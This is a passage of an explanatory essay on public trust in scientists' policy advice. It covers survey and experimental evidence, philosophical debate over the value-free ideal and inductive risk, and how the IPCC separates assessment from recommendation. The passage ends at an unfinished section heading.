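In the same survey, only 23% of people disagreed that scientists should "actively advocate for specific policies", and 21% disagreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale on such questions, so roughly half were in favour.

Americans look more divided when they have to choose between two statements. In October 2024, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W158* (2024) asked 4,798 adults which came closer to their view:

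- "Scientists should take an active role in public policy debates about scientific issues", which 51% chose.
- Scientists should "focus on establishing sound scientific facts and stay out of public policy debates", which 48% chose.

In 2019 and spring 2020, 60% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. By September 2022, only 48% did. The drop fits the critics' explanation that people saw scientists influencing policy and disliked it, but people who had lost confidence in scientists for other reasons would also want them to stay out. Tyson and Kennedy (2024), in *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*, report that 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans favour an active role.

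In the same Pew Research Center survey, only 43% of Americans thought scientific experts were usually better than other people at making good policy decisions about scientific issues. Using scientists' findings is less controversial than trusting their policy judgment. Verasight's *A majority say policy decisions should be guided by scientific research* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 62% of 1,000 Americans agreed that people should "use scientific research findings when making public policy decisions" and 10% disagreed.

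German surveys found a similar split. In *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede and colleagues, 2022), the share of people who agreed that political decisions should be based on science rose from 56% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020. The first survey asked about climate change and the second about the coronavirus, so the subject may explain some of the rise. Agreement that "it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose. The two views are consistent, because a person can want ministers to use the evidence without wanting scientists to make the decision.

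### Why people may want certainty in a crisis

Early in the pandemic, though, many Germans wanted scientists to tell politicians what to do. *A desire for authoritative science?* (Post, Bienzeisler and Lohöfener, 2021) surveyed 1,513 people between 9 and 14 April 2020, during the first lockdown. Participants rated statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). The average rating was 4.10 for "Medical researchers should clearly tell policymakers what to do in a crisis" and 3.99 for a statement that politicians should definitely put scientists' recommendations into practice.

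Two attitudes helped to predict who wanted scientists to dominate policy. One was a wish for definite information, including expert judgment that people could rely on. Someone one standard deviation above average on this measure scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on support for this role, after allowing for age, education, news habits and other factors. The other was a belief that medical knowledge is fixed, for instance that a theory once proven is "valid forever". Its effect was smaller, at about 0.17. People who looked for different opinions to make up their own minds were slightly less keen on scientists dominating policy.

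A single survey cannot show that a need for certainty caused these views, but the explanation is plausible. Most people could not check an epidemiologist's calculations, and a clear instruction was more useful than a range of estimates to a parent deciding whether to visit a grandmother. People who think medicine has one right answer to most problems may also see a doctor's recommendation as another medical fact.

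This gave politicians a reason to talk as if science had decided for them. Post and colleagues report that social media users accused Armin Laschet, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, of ignoring science after he said that virologists would not tell him what decisions he had to make. He was describing the division of labour that critics of "trust the science" recommend.

### Experiments on advocacy and disclosed values

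Surveys can't separate the effect of advocacy on trust from the effects of everything else that happened in a pandemic, but researchers can isolate it in an experiment by randomly choosing who sees a scientist advocate a policy.

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which 1,235 Americans saw a Facebook post by a fictitious climate scientist. In some versions he described a finding or a risk, and in others he called for action or for a specific policy. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants, and not when he argued for limiting carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general stayed the same. Recommending a policy was therefore not enough to reduce his credibility, though participants only had to read a Facebook post, which is far less demanding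 than obeying an order to close their shops.

In *Values in Environmental Research* (2017), Kevin Elliott and colleagues tested whether disclosing values affects a scientist's credibility. In two online experiments, participants read about a scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. The scientist assessed the evidence in one experiment and recommended a policy in the other. In some versions the scientist also stated a priority, either public health or economic growth. They found preliminary evidence that acknowledging values could lower a scientist's credibility. The effect depended on whether participants shared the scientist's values, whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy.

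Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato (2022) repeated the assessment experiment with nearly 1,000 Americans in *Values Disclosures and Trust in Science*. Participants trusted the scientist more when the conclusion was that the chemical was harmful. They also had more trust in a scientist who put public health first than in one who put economic growth first. The effect of disclosing a value therefore depends on which value it is. An epidemiologist who admitted putting lives before liberty might lose little trust with most audiences but a great deal with people who opposed lockdowns. The philosophical case for disclosing values does not depend on whether disclosure is popular.

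The experiment closest to the situation of the pandemic's scientific advisers is in *'Follow the science'* (2024). Seyd, Hamm and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States in February 2022. About half of each sample saw pairs of imaginary advisers and chose which one they would trust more for information about COVID-19. The advisers differed in eight ways, such as the quality of their work, how much data they published and whether they adjusted their decisions to politicians' beliefs. Competence was central to people's choices, but how the advisers related to ordinary people and what role their advice played in policy also mattered. The experiment did not test the slogan in the paper's title.

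### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

Scientists can endorse candidates as well as policies, as the journal *Nature* did in October 2020 when it backed Joe Biden and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*) tested the effect in an online experiment with 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the 3,885 who leaned towards Biden or Trump.

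| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

Among people who had not read about the endorsement, Trump supporters rated *Nature* 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did on how well informed it was. Reading about the endorsement widened that gap to 1.35 standard deviations, but did little to change anyone's mind about the candidates.

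The loss of trust affected behaviour. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 37% of those who had read about the redesign.

Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone reacted two to three times as strongly as those who were sure it had endorsed a candidate. This suggests they were learning something about the journal, not just responding to a reminder of politics. It may also mean that a source with a reputation for neutrality loses more trust by taking sides. But endorsing a candidate is more partisan than recommending a policy, and Zhang measured trust only minutes after people read the message.

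### Whether the slogan caused the fall in trust

None of these experiments tested what critics say about "follow the science". In a direct test, all participants would read the same order to close schools. Half would read that the science required it, and half would read what scientists expected and why ministers thought the benefits outweighed the harm. Later, everyone would learn that the scientific estimate had changed, and the experimenters would compare how much each group believed the new estimate.

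Without such a test, the American evidence shows only that trust fell after the slogan became common. The timing gives limited support to the idea that the slogan contributed. Republicans' confidence fell by 8 percentage points between April and November 2020, when the slogan was already in wide use, and by another 14 over the following year. But that year included a change of president, the vaccine campaign and the first federal vaccine mandates. Some people may have resented the mandates no matter how officials justified them. Others may have listened to politicians who attacked Fauci, or noticed mistakes and reversals in official advice.

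The size of the fall also makes a single cause unlikely. If confidence follows a bell curve, a drop from 85% to 63% is a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations. Reading about *Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in scientists generally by about 0.15 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and because Zhang's participants read one message, whereas people heard the slogan many times.

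Trust in science stayed steady in Finland, which shows that a pandemic need not damage it. This would be evidence against the critics only if Finnish leaders had also presented their policies as dictated by science. The slogan may also have had opposite effects at different times, reassuring people who wanted certainty in April 2020 and then disappointing them when the advice changed.

### Lost trust and unwarranted trust

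A fall in trust is not always a loss. Bennett distinguishes between believing scientists and doing what they recommend, and people can stop doing the second while continuing to do the first. Suppose 90 of 100 people believe scientists about how well vaccines work and also trust them to decide whether schools should close. Then 20 of the 90 realise that closing schools depends on how much children should give up for adults. They stop deferring to scientists on school closures but still believe everything scientists say about vaccines. A pollster who asks only about confidence in scientists might record a fall of 20 points, although nobody has rejected a finding.

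Pew Research Center's question cannot separate these cases, because acting in the public's best interests involves both knowledge and priorities. Zhang's use of vaccine articles comes closer to measuring the harmful kind of distrust. *Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate gave readers some reason to doubt its political neutrality, but much less reason to avoid its information about whether vaccines worked.

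Before the pandemic, Black Americans had less confidence in scientists than white Americans did. Cologna and colleagues note that low trust may sometimes be warranted, and give the example of scientists who experimented unethically on people who were not white. The gap has since largely closed, but Kennedy and Kikuchi found that it closed because white Republicans lost confidence. Black Americans have about as much confidence as they had five years earlier.

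## Whether empirical claims can be kept free of values

People who believe scientists' findings but decide for themselves what to do assume that the findings don't already contain the scientists' priorities. Philosophers who reject the value-free ideal question that assumption. They go further than Hume, who argued that facts alone never entail a policy, by claiming that scientists need moral or political values to establish some of the facts. If they are right, a minister who asks advisers only for empirical claims may receive some of their values too. Brown reports in *For Values in Science*, a survey of the debate, that rejecting the ideal is now close to a consensus among philosophers who specialise in the subject, although some still defend it.

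### Counting the dead

Even a seemingly factual count of deaths from COVID-19 depends on someone deciding how much the infection must have contributed to a death for it to be included, as the philosopher John Dupré (2020) pointed out in *"Following the science" in the COVID-19 pandemic*. The infection probably contributed something to the death of almost everyone who died with it. For many it was overwhelmingly the main cause, while others would have died anyway within a day, a week or a year.

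Britain's count of Covid deaths shows how much a figure can depend on a definition. Until August 2020, the official daily count for England included everyone who had died after ever testing positive, even someone who recovered in March and died of a heart attack in July. The government then limited the count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and the UK total fell from about 46,700 to 41,300. This removed about 5,400 deaths without any new evidence about how those people had died. The new definition was also flawed, because it left out patients who died after five weeks in intensive care.

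Once officials have fixed a definition, such as death within 28 days of a positive test, the count is an empirical matter that doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Choosing which count to put on the evening news is a value judgment, because it affects how bad the epidemic looks and how much sacrifice seems reasonable. Economists face the same difficulty. Dupré notes that they cannot total the costs of a pandemic policy without putting a value on a human life, and that even the inflation rate depends on whose purchases they measure.

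Scientists can respond by stating their definition each time they give a figure. Kevin Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, accepts that this helps but points out that they still have to choose a definition. An economist can explain how she calculated a country's gross domestic product, but she has still chosen to report that rather than the United Nations' Human Development Index, which also measures health and education.

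### Rudner's argument

The best-known argument against the value-free ideal doesn't depend on definitions. It comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, and its steps are:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
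4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgment.
6. Therefore scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We should demand much more evidence for the first, because a mistake could kill people. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

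Rudner looked for an argument that would apply even to an ideal scientist. Others had pointed out that scientists choose topics that interest them and have biases. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because a defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a topic comes before the research and that bias is a failure to do the research properly. A perfectly unbiased scientist would still have to decide when to stop asking for more evidence.

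Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Researchers face it when they choose a significance level for a statistical test. If a chemical is harmless, a test at the usual 5% level will still report an effect in about one experiment in 20. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and only a larger or better experiment can reduce both errors. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook as saying there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

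### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, rejected Rudner's first step. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do.

Suppose scientists have tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no active virus. They might be sure enough of the batch's safety for a vet to inject a pet monkey, but not for a doctor to inject a child. If they declare the batch safe or unsafe, they will apply the wrong standard for one of the two. The vet and the doctor can each apply their own standard if the scientists instead report the probability that the batch is safe.

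Jeffrey assumed that a rational person chooses the option with the best expected result, and gave the example of someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The same assumption gives a simple rule for policy. Let *p* be the probability that some action is needed, *A* the loss from acting needlessly, and *B* the loss from failing to act when action is needed.

| | Action is needed (probability *p*) | Action is not needed (probability 1 − *p*) |
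|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *A* |
| Don't act | *B* | 0 |

Each cost is measured against the better choice in that situation. *B* is therefore the harm that action would have prevented, minus what the action itself would have cost. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*A*, and the expected cost of not acting is *pB*. Acting is better if:

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*

*A* < *p*(*A* + *B*)

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

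If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is *A*/2*A*, or 50%. If failing to act is four times as bad as acting needlessly, it is *A*/5*A*, or 20%. If acting needlessly is four times as bad, it is 80%.

Suppose advisers think there is a 30% chance that hospitals will run out of beds unless the government imposes a lockdown. A minister who considers a needless lockdown as bad as running out of beds should wait, while one who considers running out of beds four times as bad should act, even though they agree about the science. Both would wait if the chance were 10% and act if it were 60%.

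The example also shows how a plain conclusion can hide a value judgment. If the advisers had said only that hospitals would probably cope, their statement would have been true. But the second minister, who needed to know whether the risk was above 20%, might have taken it as a reason to wait.

The rule leaves out the option of gathering more evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a driver who is lost at night with wolves howling nearby, and whose passenger thinks they should turn left but isn't certain. The driver has to weigh the harm of a wrong turn against the danger of staying at the crossroads. Governments deciding about masks in 2020 had a similar problem, and the harm from waiting depended partly on how fast the virus was spreading.

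Rudner had foreseen the suggestion that scientists should just report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he admitted that the objection was serious. He also admitted that nobody had a fully satisfactory theory of how to assign the probabilities, and that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability that they are true.

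How much Rudner's answer matters depends on the decision. If the advisers' 30% could be anything from 15% to 45%, the uncertainty matters to the minister with a threshold of 20% but not to the one with a threshold of 50%. The advisers can report the range and how confident they are in it. Each addition reduces the risk of a harmful mistake but never eliminates it. Brown accepts that the remaining risk may shrink at each stage, but argues that scientists cannot assume in advance that it is too small to matter.

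Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply, arguing partly that letting values affect scientific judgments conflicts with principles of science ethics. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that practical constraints on how they communicate make value judgments unavoidable.

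### Choices made before the conclusion

Jeffrey's reply concerns the end of an investigation, when scientists have their evidence and must say what it shows. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that values also enter earlier, when scientists choose their methods, classify their data and interpret their results. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

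In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats fed dioxin, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumours, first for the study, again in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The number of tumours they reported differed each time, although the slides were the same. The seven pathologists in the 1990 examination used a new classification designed to be clearer, but still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review.

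An example with invented numbers shows how borderline slides can affect a study's result. Suppose 50 rats received dioxin and 50 did not. Among the exposed rats, nine clearly have liver cancer and eight are borderline. Among the unexposed, five clearly have it and one is borderline.

| How pathologists class borderline slides | Exposed rats with cancer | Unexposed rats with cancer | Significant at the 5% level? |
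|---|---|---|---|
| Not cancer | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | No |
| Cancer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | Yes |

The first way of counting makes regulators more likely to miss a real danger, and the second makes them more likely to impose needless costs on industry. Douglas argued that when a slide is unclear, pathologists should consider which mistake would be worse. Regulators who receive only the final totals cannot make that judgment for them, because they can't tell which slides were doubtful.

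She defended an indirect role for values, in which they help decide how much evidence is enough. She rejected their direct use, such as a pathologist seeing cancer because he wants dioxin banned, since wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is. Hiding which rats received dioxin can prevent this bias, but it didn't fully work here. The higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so an experienced pathologist could often guess which group a slide came from.

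Scientists also had to choose a model of what happens at low doses. Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison has a safe dose. Researchers who study radiation assume that any amount can cause cancer, because one damaged cell can grow into a tumour. Dioxin seems to help already damaged cells multiply rather than damage DNA itself, so neither assumption clearly applies.

The rats could not settle the question. Suppose a low dose gives cancer to one extra rat in every hundred. The chance that a group of 50 contains no extra cancers at all is:

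0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

The study would therefore probably detect no effect, and the dose would look safe. But a risk of one in a hundred is 10,000 times the one in a million that US regulators then treated as acceptable. Larger groups would help, but Douglas cited a cost of about $3 million for one two-year study of 200 rats.

Douglas's argument assumes that scientists have the same moral responsibility as anyone else to consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes. A builder who doesn't know whether a beam will hold should think about who will stand under it, and Douglas held toxicologists to the same standard. Her argument therefore applies only where scientists can foresee that a mistake might hurt someone.

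Pandemic modellers had to make similar choices. They had little evidence about how many people would obey restrictions, and The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that such guesses often reflect a view about whether overestimating a measure's effects would be worse than underestimating them. The Imperial College team assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine. There is no evidence that they chose the figure for such a reason, but a minister who saw only the projected deaths could not have checked. A value judgement in a compliance figure is harder to notice than Birch's mixed judgements, which concern what the government should do, because the figure looks like a technical detail.

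### Betz's defence

Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) starts from the democratic premise that citizens and their representatives should choose a society's goals. They lose some of that power if the findings they rely on already contain the values of a few experts. Betz concedes that Douglas's argument would be very strong if scientists had to answer policy questions with a plain yes or no, but he thinks they can always give a more cautious answer.

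Jeffrey wanted probabilities, but Betz accepts many other ways of expressing doubt. Scientists can give a range, run several models, or say only that an outcome is possible. They can also state the disputed judgment as a condition. The pathologists in the invented example could write, "If borderline slides count as cancer, 34% of the exposed rats had it." They would then be reporting what follows from each way of counting without endorsing either.

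Betz proposes that scientists weaken their claims until the claims are as certain as facts everybody already relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. He imagines a frank scientist who tells ministers that she can't predict the effects of either of two policies, but can say which consequences of the first are possible and rule out some consequences of the second. She leaves the ministers to decide how much risk to take. As a real example, Betz cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's rules for how its authors should express uncertainty.

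Douglas had anticipated this defence in a later book, arguing that scientists who describe their uncertainty must still decide that the description is accurate enough. Betz answers that if a statement is cautious enough, any remaining doubt makes no practical difference. For example, we could in principle be wrong about the size of Africa, but no government plans for that possibility.

A more damaging objection is that making a claim more certain makes it less useful. Elliott gives the example of a scientist who says that some data provide evidence that a chemical "might possibly be carcinogenic". That is hard to dispute, but a regulator who would restrict the chemical at a probability of 20% needs to know whether the probability is nearer 2% or 40%. Scientists therefore have to decide how much certainty to give up to say something useful, and Elliott and Brown both argue that this decision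 is a value judgment.

Betz could reply that scientists can offer both kinds of statement, first saying what they are certain of, then giving their best estimate with a warning that it is less secure. This works well for a handful of important uncertainties but badly for the hundreds of small choices in a large study. Scientists make many of these choices out of habit, and nobody could list them all for a minister who has to decide soon. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the time and money to identify every uncertainty. He regards value-freedom as an ideal to approach, which a few overlooked choices would not defeat.

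### Four remedies

Philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with values if some will get into the evidence anyway. The borderline slides are a convenient example for comparing these proposals.

One approach is disclosure. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. A pathologist could write that she had classed borderline slides as cancer because she considered a missed danger worse than a needless regulation. Readers would then know in which direction her choice shifted the figures, but those who disagreed with it could correct for it only if she also said how many slides were borderline. Disclosure can also reduce trust in a scientist, as some of the experiments on bisphenol A suggested, though that is a poor reason to hide a judgment that affects the result.

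The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that if facts must contain some values, those values should at least be democratically legitimate. For example, a regulator answerable to elected politicians could instruct all pathologists to count borderline slides as cancer. The pathologists' own politics would then matter less, and voters could hold someone responsible for the rule. But governments don't always say what they want, as SAGE's members found, and a public's values can be bad.

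*Managing Values in Science* (2026) argues that if scientists systematically followed democratically endorsed values, science would be less able to help the public revise and improve those values. Suppose most voters cared little about the health of factory workers. Researchers who adopted that attitude would demand very strong evidence before reporting that a chemical harmed the workers, and voters might never learn the facts that would have changed their minds. The paper instead proposes what it calls Systematic Value Pluralism.

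When scientists follow fixed conventions, they don't need to consider values in each study. If everyone uses the 5% significance level, a toxicologist cannot quietly relax it to get a chemical banned or tighten it to keep one on sale. Stephen John (2015), who studied research on neonicotinoid pesticides, argued that scientists have good ethical and political reasons to keep such values out of their public communication. A fixed standard helps because public statements reach people with very different things at stake, and all of them can know how much evidence scientists required before making the statement.

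*Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (Uygun Tunc and Tunc, 2025) offers a newer defence of conventions. It argues that scientists can justify a standard of evidence by the long-run reliability of their methods, without appealing to social values. Critics say that any such standard is arbitrary, but the paper replies that standards based on social values are arbitrary too and also hinder the search for truth.

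This is a reasonable way to build knowledge over decades, but it is less helpful to a regulator who must decide now, because a rule that strictly limits false alarms can miss many real dangers when studies are small. Conventions also leave room for judgment, which is why the pathologists needed a vote to apply their new classification.

The last remedy is to report results under several sets of values, as the table of invented slides does. Readers who fear a missed danger can use the second row, and readers who fear needless regulation can use the first. This gives the public more control than the other remedies, but it soon becomes unwieldy. A study with ten choices, each with two reasonable options, can be analyzed in 2^10 = 1,024 ways.

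However, many of those results will usually support the same conclusion. The philosophers Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga, whose work Brown discusses, suggest concentrating on the points where scientists with different values would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. If dioxin looked dangerous however the pathologists classified the borderline slides, their choice would hardly matter.

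The remedies therefore work best together. Scientists can follow conventions for routine choices, to avoid arguing about each one, and report alternative results where a choice would change the conclusion. Where the public needs a single figure, such as a daily death count, an accountable official can choose the definition and publish the reasons. Disclosing the choices is useful in every case, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell which ones to question.

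### Imperfect separation can still be useful

Even if scientists can never completely separate facts from values, it does not follow that trying is pointless. The Philosophers' Magazine compares the problem to a jam doughnut. We can say that a doughnut has jam in it only because we can tell jam from dough. Similarly, someone who complains that a scientific finding contains a value judgment is already distinguishing facts from values.

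Philosophers disagree about whether this rescues the value-free ideal. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel states the ideal as a rule that scientists should avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible". In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025), Elliott distinguishes many versions of it, some of which may be defensible. Brown insists that anyone who allows any values into scientific reasoning has given up the ideal. Menon and Stegenga think scientists should usually act as if science ought to be value-free, even though it can't be. Brown objects that scientists would need values to decide when to make an exception.

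He is right about that, but a scientist who needs values to decide on an exception can still keep them out of the many choices where no exception arises. Much of this disagreement is about what the term should cover. Brown and Elliott both think philosophers should now focus on how to manage values in science, which requires finding out where the values are.

Claims also differ in how much they depend on values. Redefining a COVID-19 death lowered the British total by about 12%, but no sensible definition would have lowered it to 400. Whether schools should close depends more on values, since two people who accept the same figures can reach opposite conclusions. The borderline slides fall somewhere in between, because how researchers count them determines whether the study detects a danger.

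If scientists' findings may reflect their own priorities, elected politicians have more reason to question those findings and to make the final policy decisions themselves. But politicians and companies can also abuse this argument. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology describes how some industries paid scientists to attack research on climate and pollution as politically motivated, while concealing what their own staff knew about the hazards of their products. They could do this partly because the public expected science to be entirely free of values. No study could meet that standard, so anyone who disliked a finding could dismiss it without showing that a value judgment had changed the result.

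## How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change separates assessment from recommendation

Climate scientists have faced such attacks for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988 to assess climate research, has a rule meant to keep its reports out of politics. The panel tells governments what is happening to the climate and what they could do about it, but leaves the decision to them. Later assessments of biodiversity and AI have borrowed from the IPCC's design.

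### Where the rule is written

The IPCC words this rule in several ways. In its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) requires its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", although the reports may discuss factors that matter to particular policies. In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) defines a summary for policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The best-known wording is in a fact sheet, where the IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive".

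Neutrality is harder to achieve than avoiding prescription, because a report that recommends no policy can still favor some policies by leaving others out.

Governments also disagree about what counts as prescription. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes years of argument over the "burning embers", a diagram whose colours show how risks grow as the world warms. Its creators wanted to help governments decide how much warming was dangerous. One American reviewer thought an early version of this work was so prescriptive that it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to discuss 2°C more closely as a possible target.

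### How governments approve a summary

The full reports run to thousands of pages, so most policymakers rely on the summaries. Each summary goes through these steps:

1. Governments agree on the report's outline.
2. Scientists draft the chapters from published research. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second.
3. The scientists leading the report draft a summary, and governments comment on it in writing.
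4. Delegates and authors meet for about a week and go through the summary line by line.
5. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.

A sentence passes when no delegation still objects to it. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck, who observed the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes how the panel handles objections. The chair may send a few objectors to a "huddle" at the back of the room, or a larger number to a "contact group" led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

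The authors sit on a podium and check each proposed change against the chapters. They have some bargaining power, because the panel would face severe criticism if governments changed a statement without the authors' consent. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that in 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The governments became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

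The IPCC (2024) defends the approval process, arguing that it makes summaries clearer and that the authors keep them scientifically sound. De Pryck agrees that most government comments improve the text. Approval also makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding later in climate negotiations. In 2018, however, the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then put on record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

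The authors can more easily stop a government from adding a sentence the chapters don't support than from deleting a true finding, because a summary without that finding is still consistent with the chapters.

### A carbon budget as a conditional statement

A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) people can still emit without pushing warming past a chosen limit. Scientists can calculate it because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted.

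Human activity had warmed the world by an average of 1.24°C over the decade 2016–2025. Other gases and pollutants will probably add about 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for CO2 if the limit is 1.5°C. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, so the budget from the middle of that decade is:

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 billion tonnes

People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and scientists set aside another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. That leaves about 136 billion. These inputs are rounded, and the published figure is 130 billion.

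That figure gives only an even chance of staying under 1.5°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts the budget for an 83% chance at 30 billion tonnes. The table shows the budget from the start of 2026 for different limits and probabilities. The years in brackets assume emissions stay at the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026.

| Limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
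|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 (3.0 years) | 80 (1.8 years) | 30 (0.7 years) |
| 1.7°C | 500 (11.5 years) | 390 (9.0 years) | 300 (6.9 years) |
| 2°C | 1,050 (24.2 years) | 860 (19.9 years) | 690 (15.9 years) |

The first entry means that if people want an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, and if they cut other pollutants as the scientists assume, they can emit about 130 billion more tonnes of CO2. This conditional statement is an empirical claim, and new evidence can change it. The even-chance budget was also 130 billion tonnes a year earlier. People had since emitted 42 billion tonnes, but the budget did not shrink because scientists found that warming had increased less than they expected.

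The limit on warming is a value judgment that governments made in the 2015 Paris Agreement, when they agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. Scientists can estimate how many more people will face dangerous heat at 2°C, but they can't determine through research alone what number is acceptable.

The choice of what probability of success to accept is also a value judgment because, as in other cases of inductive risk, it depends on how bad failure would be. Someone whose island would flood might refuse a plan with a 50% chance of failing. For an 83% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the world had already used up its carbon budget by about September 2026.

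The estimates also depend on assumptions about other pollutants, for example that methane emissions will fall by roughly half between 2020 and 2050. Larger or smaller cuts in these pollutants could raise or lower the budget by about 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the whole even-chance budget for 1.5°C.

Public statements often leave out some of these conditions. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gave a newer estimate of the budget, 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions. It defined the budget as the CO2 "that can be emitted before warming reaches 1.5°C", which specifies a temperature but no probability. A reader could easily mistake the budget for a fixed physical quantity.

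A carbon budget also does not determine who may use it. An equal split of 130 billion tonnes would give each person about 16 tonnes, but countries that industrialised late could object that others have already emitted far more than their share.

### The 2014 dispute over income groups

That question of fairness lay behind the panel's best-known dispute over neutrality. In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve a summary by Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), they first argued about whether the summary should mention the panel's neutrality. Saudi Arabia and China wanted it to state that it did not recommend particular goals. Switzerland, Tanzania and Norway thought this superfluous because the panel's reports are not meant to be prescriptive. The delegates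 agreed to write that the report assessed options without recommending any.

The bigger dispute was over data. The Center for American Progress compared the final summary with a leaked draft and found that governments had cut figures and text that sorted countries into four income groups. The draft had attributed rising emissions mostly to growth in developing economies, especially China. The Third Pole cited newspaper reports that developing countries feared the graphs would let industrialised countries reopen the question of how to share the burden of cutting emissions. At the time, governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement.

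The income groups stayed in the full report, and the IPCC (2014) recorded reservations about them from 13 delegations. The 13 included major oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but also India and the Maldives, a low-lying country highly vulnerable to rising seas.

The objectors had a reasonable argument. One review comment published by the IPCC warned that income groups could mislead policymakers because countries move between them. China was a low-income country for much of the 1990s but an upper-middle-income one by 2014, so a graph that uses the 2014 groups counts its emissions from those earlier years as an upper-middle-income country's. The same comment asked for figures on historical emissions per person by world region, which would have shifted attention to the countries that industrialised first. The choice of how to group countries can steer readers even when the figures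 are accurate.

But that is an argument for showing several groupings, not for deleting one. The summary could have shown the income graph next to one of historical emissions so readers could compare them. Under the panel's procedures, approval is a check that a summary matches the full report, and these figures did match it. The governments that objected had a direct interest in what the graphs implied. The deletion was therefore mainly political, even though the objectors could defend it on grounds of neutrality. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of one for them.

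De Pryck mentions two proposed remedies. The panel could draw more attention to the chapters and to its technical summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down. Or a separate body, free of government influence, could address the most controversial political questions.

### Mapping several pathways

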